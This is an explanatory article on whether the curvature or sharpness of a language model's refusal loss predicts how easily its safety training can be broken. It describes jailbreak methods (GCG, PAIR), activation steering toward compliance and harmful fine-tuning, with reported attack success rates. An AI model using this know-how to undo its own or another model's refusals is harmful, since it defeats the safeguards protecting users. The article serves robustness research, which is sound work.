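# Does the sharpness of a language model's safety behavior predict how easily it can be attacked?

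## What would it mean for sharpness to predict vulnerability?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and picks one with a high score. After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, the model will often comply with harmful requests. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches it to refuse them, usually with some version of "I can't help with that". The model then refuses plainly worded harmful requests fairly reliably, but someone who wants the harmful answer may still get it by rewording the prompt, editing the model's internal states or briefly training it further.

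Sharpness, a term from optimization, is how much a model's loss rises when something the loss depends on changes slightly. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's behavior is from what its developers want, and training lowers it. A loss with low sharpness is called flat. If a model's refusals are sharp in this sense, a small change may be enough to undo them, and an evaluator could in principle discover this without first inventing the attack. Whether that works depends on what "predict" means and on how firmly the model refuses to begin with.

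### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, then adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that define it) to make those answers more probable. The loss is the negative log-probability of the wanted answer, summed over its tokens and averaged over the training set. For safety, the training set mixes ordinary prompts and normal answers with toxic prompts and refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the set was often enough to get safe answers to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

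Developers can also weight the two kinds of example, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) does:

loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts, with refusals as the wanted answers) + (1 − α) × (loss on benign prompts, with normal answers)

A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that one popular variant needs no separate reward model.

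The choice of training method matters a good deal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before deciding, and with a preference method called ORPO. They then attacked the resulting models with two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge which attacks succeeded. They also counted refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. The attack success and refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

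| Training | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Some of ORPO's lead may come from its data. ORPO requires answer pairs, so it used a different set of about 11,000 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000. Even so, models with the same starting point ended up with very different attack success rates, and a useful predictor would have to account for such gaps.

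Safety training seems to act mainly on how strongly a model leans towards refusing. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. They scored the lean with a formula that can serve as a refusal margin:

margin = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens)

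The margin is positive when words that open a refusal score higher than words that open an answer. In all 18 pairs, post-training increased the feed-forward layers' contribution to this margin on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. It did not systematically improve how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal states. The base models already carried that information.

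The margin is informative by itself. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar quantity while four open models answered 60 harmful prompts under each of three attacks. Its average over the first five tokens separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They measured this with the attack already in the prompt, so it is more an early sign of the model's failure than a forecast. Still, anyone who proposes sharpness as a predictor should show that it adds predictive information beyond the margin, which takes much less computation to measure.

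### Three places to push

An attacker can change the prompt, the model's internal states or its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of attack, using five on prompts and six on the model itself.

Attacks in input space leave the model alone. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's own gradients to find a string of tokens which, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Another attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request over and over in response to feedback. Tokens are discrete, so there is no such thing as moving one slightly. Researchers who want small steps work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. (Che and colleagues group embedding changes with attacks on internal states. Most work on curvature treats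 them as changes to the input.)

Adversarial prompts still work on deployed systems. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had broken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran. Safeguards can include filters and monitors as well as refusal training, so the cost of breaking a system does not measure its refusals alone.

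In activation space, the attacker edits the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Nguyen and colleagues write the usual edit as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and α (unrelated to the training weight above) sets the strength. A positive α steers towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance.

Weight-space attacks permanently change the model, usually by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples, though fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Attacks on activations or weights require more than chat access. The attacker needs public or leaked weights, although a paid fine-tuning service is enough for fine-tuning attacks.

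### Slope, curvature and margin

The same piece of calculus describes a small push in any of the three spaces. Let L be a loss and z whatever the attacker can move: embeddings, activations or weights. For a small step r, the second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(z + r) ≈ L(z) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each coordinate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as z moves. The gradient term grows in proportion to the size of the step, while the Hessian term grows with its square, so doubling the step quadruples the Hessian term. Researchers usually summarize H with a single number, such as its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction.

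Now take the refusal margin with its sign reversed as the loss. A model that refuses with margin m starts at −m, and the refusal breaks when the loss reaches zero. Suppose the attacker moves in one fixed direction, along which the loss has slope s and curvature c. After a distance t the loss has risen by st + ½ct². Setting that equal to m and solving for t gives the breaking distance:

t = (√(s² + 2cm) − s) / c

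With zero slope this reduces to √(2m/c).

Two imaginary models both have zero slope. Model A has a margin of 1 and a curvature of 2, so its refusal breaks at a distance of √(2 × 1/2) = 1. Model B has a margin of 4 and a curvature of 4, so its refusal breaks at √(2 × 4/4), or about 1.41. Although B is twice as sharp, the attacker has to push it 41% further. If B's margin were 1, it would break at about 0.71, before A. The model with the lower ratio of margin to curvature breaks first, so B breaks before A only if its margin is less than twice A's. The curvatures alone are therefore not enough to tell which model breaks first.

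*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) does the general version of this calculation for image classifiers, varying the pixels. It gives lower and upper bounds on the length of the shortest step, in any direction, that would change the classifier's decision. The lower bound combines the full length of the gradient with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, since no direction can be steeper or more curved than that. The upper bound is the length of the step needed along the most curved direction. As the gradient shrinks to zero, both bounds approach √(2m/c). The paper says that small curvature is beneficial "when the other parameters are kept fixed".

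It also matters which function's curvature one measures. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020), which also studies classifiers, links robustness to the curvature of the margin between the correct class and its rivals. The individual class scores can curve sharply without reducing robustness, as long as they curve together. By the same reasoning, a sharply curved refusal score need not be fragile if the compliance score curves with it.

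The example assumes zero slope for simplicity, which suits some spaces better than others. The assumption is reasonable in weight space because training stops near a point where the average loss no longer falls in any direction, so the gradient there is small. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the safety-trained model is already optimal on its safety examples, and calls this assumption idealized. The gradient term then drops out, and the damage to the model's safety behavior from a small weight change Δθ is approximately ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's outputs change as its weights move in each direction.

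Prompts are different, because nobody has optimized a harmful request to sit at a flat point of the refusal margin. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue on theoretical grounds that safety-trained models can keep what they call refusal-escape directions. These are small changes to a harmful prompt's embeddings that shift the model from refusing towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful. The shift is first-order, meaning it comes from slope rather than curvature. To remove these directions, the model's attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel contributions from other parts of the network while the model still answered ordinary requests properly. The proof relies on assumptions about how a model represents harmfulness that are hard to check.

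If Chen and colleagues are right, curvature may matter less than slope for prompts. For example, if model B's margin and curvature stay the same, a slope of 2 reduces its breaking distance to exactly 1, the same as A's, and a slope of 4 reduces it to 0.73.

The Taylor expansion is also accurate only near the starting point, and an adversarial prompt may differ from the original request by dozens of tokens. Slope and curvature measured at the original request may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model responds to the adversarial prompt. Chen and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a continuous path through embedding space and add up the shifts along the whole path.

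### Four claims behind one word

The claim that sharpness predicts vulnerability can refer to at least four different findings, and each requires a different experiment.

Sharpness might distinguish attack prompts from benign ones given to the same model. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, defined refusal loss as the probability that a model does not refuse a given prompt, which they estimated from several sampled answers. On two 7-billion-parameter chat models, they found this loss steeper around malicious prompts than around benign ones, and they built a detector that flags steep prompts. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, the detector cut the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%. It measures the loss's slope in embedding space, not its curvature. It also rejects any prompt that the model refuses more than half the time, so the reduction isn't due to slope alone.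 Because every comparison is between prompts given to the same model, the result doesn't show whether sharpness can predict which of two models is safer.

A separate claim is that sharpness can rank models by vulnerability. Testing it means measuring one sharpness number and one attack success rate for each model, then checking whether the two orderings agree. Unequal margins can make them disagree. The order of attack success rates can also depend on the attack. In experiments by Park and colleagues, an attack spread over several conversation turns succeeded on 5% of prompts against Mistral and 40% against Qwen. A role-play template called DeepInception reversed the order, succeeding on 80% against Mistral and 58.3% against Qwen, so no single number per model could have predicted both orderings.

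The nearest thing to a positive result on ranking comes from Che and colleagues, who found that the success of some attacks on weights and activations correlated, across models, with the success of held-out prompt attacks. However, they used the success of other attacks as the predictor, not a measure of sharpness. Their attacks also tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge that the models had been trained to forget, rather than to overcome refusal.

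Third, sharpness might predict which fine-tuning runs will remove a model's refusals. Springer and colleagues make a claim of this kind about sharpness in weight space, where the outcome is a drop in the probability of safe answers. Their prediction applies to a model and a fine-tuning task together, because in their formula a sharp direction does harm only to the extent that the weights move along it. The same model could therefore keep its refusals after fine-tuning on one dataset and lose them after fine-tuning on another.

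The strongest claim is causal: lowering sharpness makes a model harder to break. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) applies this idea to training language models. The method first identifies the neurons most closely tied to safety. At intervals during training, it shifts their weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the shifted model to compute the next update. This is a selective form of sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to do well with both its current weights and the worst nearby ones.

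Testing whether sharpness causes vulnerability requires changing the sharpness and measuring how well attacks then work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for image classifiers by adding a penalty on input curvature during training. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to a level not far below that of adversarial training, the standard defense, in which a classifier learns from attacked images. This is better evidence than a correlation, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2% for one of their networks, so the penalty had changed more than the curvature. Similarly, a training method that flattens a language model's loss could easily raise its refusal margin too, and the model would then resist attacks better even if the flattening had no effect. An experimenter can distinguish the two effects only by measuring the margin before and after training.

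## How is sharpness measured, and what can distort the number?

Researchers first studied sharpness to explain generalization, which is how well a neural network does on data it was not trained on. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) quotes their definition of a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ...". Inside such a region, the network still works if its weights are rounded to a few digits, so it has a short description. By an argument from information theory, a network with a short description is less likely to have merely memorized its training data.

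Keskar and colleagues supported the idea with experiments in 2017. Training on small batches of examples tended to reach flatter minima with lower test error, while large batches led to sharper minima and more errors, as Walter, Adilova and colleagues recount in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Safety researchers apply the same intuition to compliance under attack instead of mistakes on new data.

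### Average, worst case and direction

Let w be the weights, L the loss and δ a change to the weights. The two basic definitions both ask how much the loss rises, but for different changes:

average-case sharpness = average of L(w + δ) − L(w), where each entry of δ is random noise with standard deviation ρ

worst-case sharpness = largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), where δ has length at most ρ

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) relates average-case and worst-case sharpness to the Hessian when ρ is small. Average-case sharpness is approximately ρ²/2 times the trace, which is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The gradient doesn't affect it, because a random step is as likely to go uphill as downhill. At a minimum of the loss, worst-case sharpness is approximately ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Away from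 a minimum, it is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

Two models can have the same trace but very different largest eigenvalues. For example, if a model has a million weights and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.0001 in all the others, its trace is about 200. A second model with a curvature of 0.0002 in every direction has the same trace, but its largest eigenvalue is 500,000 times smaller. Random noise would raise the loss of both models by the same amount on average, but an attacker who found the first model's one sharp direction would do far more damage to that model than to the second.

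Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible, so *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measures the curvature along the fine-tuning update itself. Because the update is known only after fine-tuning, this directional curvature is better for explaining damage than for forecasting it.

### Estimating sharpness in a large model

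The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. But software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without building it, by differentiating the gradient along that vector. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and rescales it. The vector turns towards the most curved direction, and the factor by which each multiplication stretches it approaches the largest eigenvalue. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the Lanczos algorithm, a related but more efficient method, on language models with 93 million and 170 million weights.

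The trace of the Hessian H can be estimated from random directions, without finding a specific one. Hutchinson's estimator draws a random vector v, computes vᵀHv and averages over many draws. If the entries of v are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the contributions of the off-diagonal entries average to zero, leaving the trace. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) used this estimator on a model with 1 billion weights.

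Both methods become awkward at larger scales. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives these methods need, and that eigenvalue solvers can take hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge. Their alternative, critical sharpness, uses only the loss itself. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, a downhill step overshoots far enough to raise the loss when the learning rate, which sets the step size, exceeds 2/λ. Kalra and colleagues therefore find the learning rate at which the loss starts to rise and divide 2 by it to estimate the curvature. To find that rate, they take the direction of a training update, double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed the point, and narrow the bracket by binary search. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the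 loss, and they applied it to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model.

However, critical sharpness can miss dangerous directions. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with more weight on directions closely aligned with the gradient. A very sharp direction at right angles to the gradient contributes nothing.

Kalra and colleagues also define a relative version, which measures how far the weights can move along an update for one task before the loss on another task rises. They used it to estimate how much general web text to mix into math training so that OLMo-2 7B would keep its general abilities. The measurements suggested about 70% web text, while the best compromise in actual training runs was about 60%. With a refusal loss as the second task, the same method would estimate how far a fine-tuning run can go before refusals weaken.

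Average-case sharpness is the easiest to estimate, since one can add noise to the weights several times and average the effect. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) did this for models with up to 8 billion weights in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They measured the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's predictions with and without noise, rather than the rise in loss. For small noise, this approximates the trace of the Fisher information matrix, up to a constant factor. They checked it against the true sharpness, which they define as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, only on a model with 14 million weights. Because an average can be far from the worst case, there is some doubt about whether the estimate tracks true sharpness in the larger models.

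Andriushchenko and colleagues estimated worst-case sharpness at a chosen radius with Auto-PGD, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers. They applied it to the model's weights instead of an image's pixels. The algorithm takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss while staying within the radius, and about 20 steps were usually enough. Because the search can miss the true maximum, its result is a lower bound on worst-case sharpness.

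### Training for low sharpness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights that minimize the highest loss within distance ρ. Finding that highest loss exactly at every update would be too slow, so SAM approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to w, and take an ordinary downhill step from w using the new gradient.

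Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The kind of sharpness that SAM reduces depends on the batch size. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that SAM lowers the trace when each batch is a single example, and the largest eigenvalue when each batch is the whole training set. An evaluator who knows only that a developer used SAM therefore cannot tell which measure of sharpness went down, or whether refusals became firmer.

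### One function, two sharpness values

Sharpness has a more basic problem, which is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different sharpness. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs give the same output for every input. The Hessian at such a minimum has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the larger one is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to w₂ at (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 1.1, for a loss of 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) doubles the output to 2, for a loss of 0.5, which is a hundred times as high.

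Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. At any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and the trace rises with it. Measuring the volume of the flat region doesn't help either, because in these networks it is infinite around every minimum. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow similar rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that in vision transformers, scaling up an attention layer's query weights and scaling down its key weights by the same factor leaves its output unchanged.

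The imbalance can also come from the starting weights, not just from a change made after training. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant throughout training, so an initial imbalance persists. Two developers could therefore report different sharpness for the same function just because they chose different starting weights.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker changes the input or the weights. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) respond identically to every input, so any attack through the input works equally well on both, even though the second is 50 times as sharp. Raw sharpness in weight space therefore cannot reliably predict jailbreaks. For attacks on the weights, the difference is partly real, since a change of a given size does more damage at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues similarly point out that rescaling the input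 changes slopes measured in input space. Embedding scales vary between language models, so curvature per unit of embedding distance isn't directly comparable across them.

There are two main repairs. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes each weight's perturbation proportional to the weight's own size, so that a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, multiplies the curvature in one layer by the size of that layer's weights. Walter and colleagues use a simplified form, which they call relative sharpness because higher values mean a sharper loss:

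relative sharpness = (squared length of the layer's weights) × (trace of the Hessian for that layer)

Both repairs work in the two-weight example, where w₂ is the last layer.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue, adaptive | 2 | 2 |
| Relative sharpness of w₂ | 1 | 1 |

Neither repair removes the effect of the model's confidence, which can make a loss look flat for reasons unrelated to the weights' scale.

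### Do flatter models generalize better?

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness usually does not predict generalization. They compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples, since changing either changes the loss surface. For 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its rank correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative. Among versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches.

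Their one experiment on language used 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed. On one set of deliberately tricky sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

A smaller experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues suggests why earlier studies had been more encouraging. They trained 200 convolutional networks on small images, and sharpness tracked test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across all 200 networks, however, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. Sharpness mainly reflected the learning rate, which sometimes helps generalization and sometimes harms it. A study that ranks language models by vulnerability could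 go wrong in the same way, especially if the models come from different developers and so differ in architecture and training data as well as learning rate.

Newer work on language models mostly studies instead how well a model keeps its existing abilities when someone changes its weights. It also shows that sharpness changes a lot during pre-training. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues are high just after training starts and then drop quickly. In OLMo-2 7B, Kalra and colleagues found a similar early drop in critical sharpness, followed by a steady rise through the rest of training. The rise fits the 2/λ rule, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and smaller steps remain stable in sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues saw this clearly in two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant until late in training. The models' estimated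 sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply.

Sharper models also forgot more. In one of those two models, SmolLM3-3B, sharpness and the accuracy lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pre-training. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is only correlational. Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.709 between the Hessian trace of 1-billion-weight models and their scores after fine-tuning, so flatter models tended to score higher. However, they tested only seven learning-rate schedules at that size, and most of the scores were within about a point of each other.

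Watts and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the sharpness themselves. They pre-trained language models of 20 million to 150 million weights with either SAM or a standard optimizer, then fine-tuned them on code, math and other data. In their main comparison, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 for the standard model and by 0.1 for the SAM model when both reached the same fine-tuning loss. SAM models still forgot less when both started from equal pre-training loss, which makes it unlikely that SAM had merely slowed training. In a 1-billion-weight model, using SAM only for a late stage of training reduced forgetting after math fine-tuning by 31%, but it did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

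Watts and colleagues also checked how well the second-order Taylor expansion predicts the loss after fine-tuning. It usually overestimated the loss, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. At high learning rates, curvature therefore gives only a rough upper bound on the loss.

Changing the optimizer can also change more than flatness. Nexus, a pre-training method, is designed to find weights close to good solutions for many tasks at once. *Nexus* (2026) reports that partway through pre-training a 1-billion-weight model, the largest eigenvalue was 1.609 with the method and 8.330 with a standard optimizer. It is unknown how much of the method's benefit comes from flatness and how much from closeness to those solutions.

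The learning rate can explain both these results and the apparently contrary finding that flatter CLIP models did worse. A high learning rate in pre-training leaves a flat model that later fine-tuning disturbs less. A high learning rate in fine-tuning also tends to produce a flat model, but one that has already lost some of what it learned in pre-training. Low sharpness can therefore go with either good or bad retention, depending on whether the model became flat in pre-training or fine-tuning. None of these studies measured refusals, and a model could keep its general abilities while losing its safety behavior.

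### Sharpness of which loss?

The obvious loss for pre-training is the one that developers minimize, but there are several candidates for refusal. One is the negative log-probability of a fixed refusal, as in supervised fine-tuning. Another is the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, which is low when the model is unlikely to give it. Both vary smoothly with the weights but depend on exact wording. If a small change makes the model refuse in different words, the first loss rises even though the model is just as safe.

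A third candidate avoids this by having a judge, often another language model, read each answer and mark it safe or unsafe. The refusal loss is the share of answers marked unsafe. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, used scores of this kind and found that larger models have broad regions of weight space in which the score stays the same, and that it collapses suddenly outside them. When they used likelihoods instead, the surface was smooth. Inside the flat regions, the wording of the answers often changed, but the answers stayed correct.

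A score that moves in steps has zero slope and curvature almost everywhere, so its Hessian can't show how close the next step is. Researchers instead have to apply perturbations of a finite size and see when the model's answers change. *Gradient Cuff* smooths the score by averaging the verdicts on several sampled answers, but with ten samples the average can only move in steps of 10 percentage points.

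The choice of loss can even reverse which of two models looks sharper. The imaginary models from earlier, A (margin 1, curvature 2) and B (margin 4, curvature 4), show how, given that A breaks first. If each model can give only one refusal and one harmful answer, the margin m fixes the probability of refusing at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 73% for A and 98% for B. When the slope is zero, the curvature of the first loss is the margin's curvature times the probability of complying, which makes A look sharper. The curvature of the second loss is the margin's curvature times the probability of refusing, which makes B look sharper.

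| Refusal loss | Curvature for A | Curvature for B | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin, sign reversed | 2 | 4 | B |
| Negative log-probability of the refusal | 0.54 | 0.07 | A |
| Log-probability of the harmful answer | 1.46 | 3.93 | B |
| Judge's verdict on the more likely answer | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Only sharpness computed from the negative log-probability of the refusal identifies A, the model that breaks first. It does so because A assigns its refusal a lower probability to begin with, even though A's margin is less curved than the other model's. A study that found that this kind of sharpness predicts attack success might therefore have measured little more than the refusal margin.

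## Does a flat minimum in the weights protect against altered inputs?

A jailbreak changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone, but flatness in weight space could still matter because, in a linear layer, any change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. If the loss barely rises under every small weight change, it should also barely rise under small input changes. Walter and colleagues work out how much of this argument holds in a real network. Nearly all the experiments on the question, including theirs, use image classifiers, where the input is a grid of pixel values and the failure is a wrong label.

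### From an input change to a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and an attacker adds d to the input. The output becomes W(x + d) = Wx + Wd. The layer would give the same output for the original x if its weights were W + Δ, where

Δ = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

This works because xᵀx = ‖x‖², so Δx = Wd. The size of Δ is at most ‖W‖ × ‖d‖/‖x‖. Changing the input by 1% of its length therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by at most 1% of their size. Because both changes are relative, relative sharpness, which includes a factor for the size of the weights, suits this argument better than raw curvature.

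The weight change depends on x, so each input needs a different one. The loss must therefore be flat at each input, which is a stronger condition than flatness of the average loss. If the loss is sharply curved for one image in a thousand and has no curvature for the rest, the average curvature is only a thousandth of that image's, but an attacker who can choose the input will look for that image.

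Real networks are not linear, so Walter and colleagues split the network in two. The first part, the feature extractor φ, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The second part multiplies the features by a last weight matrix w and applies the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. They assume that φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance d moves the features by at most Ld.
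2. If the features have length at least r, they change by a fraction t of their length, where t is at most Ld/r.
3. The last layer is linear, so this feature change is equivalent to changing w by the same fraction t.
4. A Taylor expansion in w then limits how much the loss can rise.

For a network with k classes and m features, at a minimum of the loss and with inputs of length at most 1, the result is

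rise in loss ≤ d²L²κ / (2r²) + d³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

Here κ is the relative sharpness of the last layer. The first term comes from curvature. The second uses the loss's third derivative to bound how much the curvature can change along the way.

### Why the guaranteed distance stops growing

If an evaluator tolerates a rise in loss of ε, the bound gives a distance within which no input change can exceed it. A flatter last layer makes this distance larger, but only up to a point. When κ reaches zero, the second term remains, and the distance is

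d = (r/L²) × (24ε/km)^⅓

A hypothetical classifier with 10 classes, 500 features, L = 2, r = 1 and a tolerance of 1 shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Relative sharpness | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.042 |

Reducing sharpness a hundredfold, from 300 to 3, extends the guarantee by about a third, and reducing it from 3 to 0 adds less than 1%. Halving L would quadruple the limit. Reducing sharpness has a limited effect because sharpness describes the loss at only one point. Even if the curvature there is zero, it can grow as soon as the input changes, and only a smooth feature extractor keeps it from growing quickly.

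Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a tight guarantee. Its limit on how far the input can move also shrinks sharply as the last layer grows. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features has 26,000 times as many entries in that layer as the imaginary classifier, so with the same L, r and tolerance, its limit would be about 30 times smaller. Changing even one token would probably move the input much further than that.

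A second obstacle is that a language model's last layer could be perfectly flat while earlier layers remained sharp. Walter and colleagues study only the last layer because, in a network of linear layers and rectified linear units, all the curvature originates there and the earlier layers pass it backwards without adding any. If the last layer's Hessian is zero, every earlier layer's is too. They say in a footnote that this fails for transformers, since attention can introduce curvature of its own. Attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, so its output is not piecewise linear.

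### Confidence can pass for flatness

For the usual classification loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, Walter and colleagues derive an exact formula for the relative sharpness of the last layer on a single input:

κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over the classes, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j. Each term p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so a confident model has a flat loss. The formula does not include the correct label, so a model that is 99.99% sure of a wrong answer has the same sharpness as one that is 99.99% sure of the right answer, if their weights and features have the same size.

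A small example makes the problem concrete. Take a classifier with two classes whose features have length 1, and let the two rows of w point in opposite directions, each with length a. Then ‖w‖² = 2a² and the sum is 2p(1 − p), so

κ = 4a²p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the chosen class. If the features point exactly along the first row, the two scores are a and −a, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ). For a = 1, p is 88% and κ is about 0.42. For a = 5, p is 99.995% and κ is about 0.0045. Multiplying the weights by 5 has made the loss more than 90 times as flat, because the uncertainty 1 − p shrinks exponentially while the squared size of the weights grows only 25-fold.

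The two classifiers nevertheless give every input the same label. Both switch to the second class when the features have turned by 90 degrees, so an attacker needs an equally large change to the input to fool either one. The table shows both classifiers as the features turn away from the correct class.

| Angle turned | Label | κ, a = 1 | κ, a = 5 | Loss, a = 1 | Loss, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
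| 0° | Right | 0.42 | 0.0045 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| 60° | Right | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 90° | Tie | 1.00 | 25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100° | Wrong | 0.97 | 12.7 | 0.88 | 1.90 |
| 180° | Wrong | 0.42 | 0.0045 | 2.13 | 10.0 |

The classifier with larger weights is flat in a wide region around the original input, very sharp at the decision boundary, and flat again where it is confidently wrong. Someone who measured sharpness only at the original input would conclude that it is the safer of the two classifiers.

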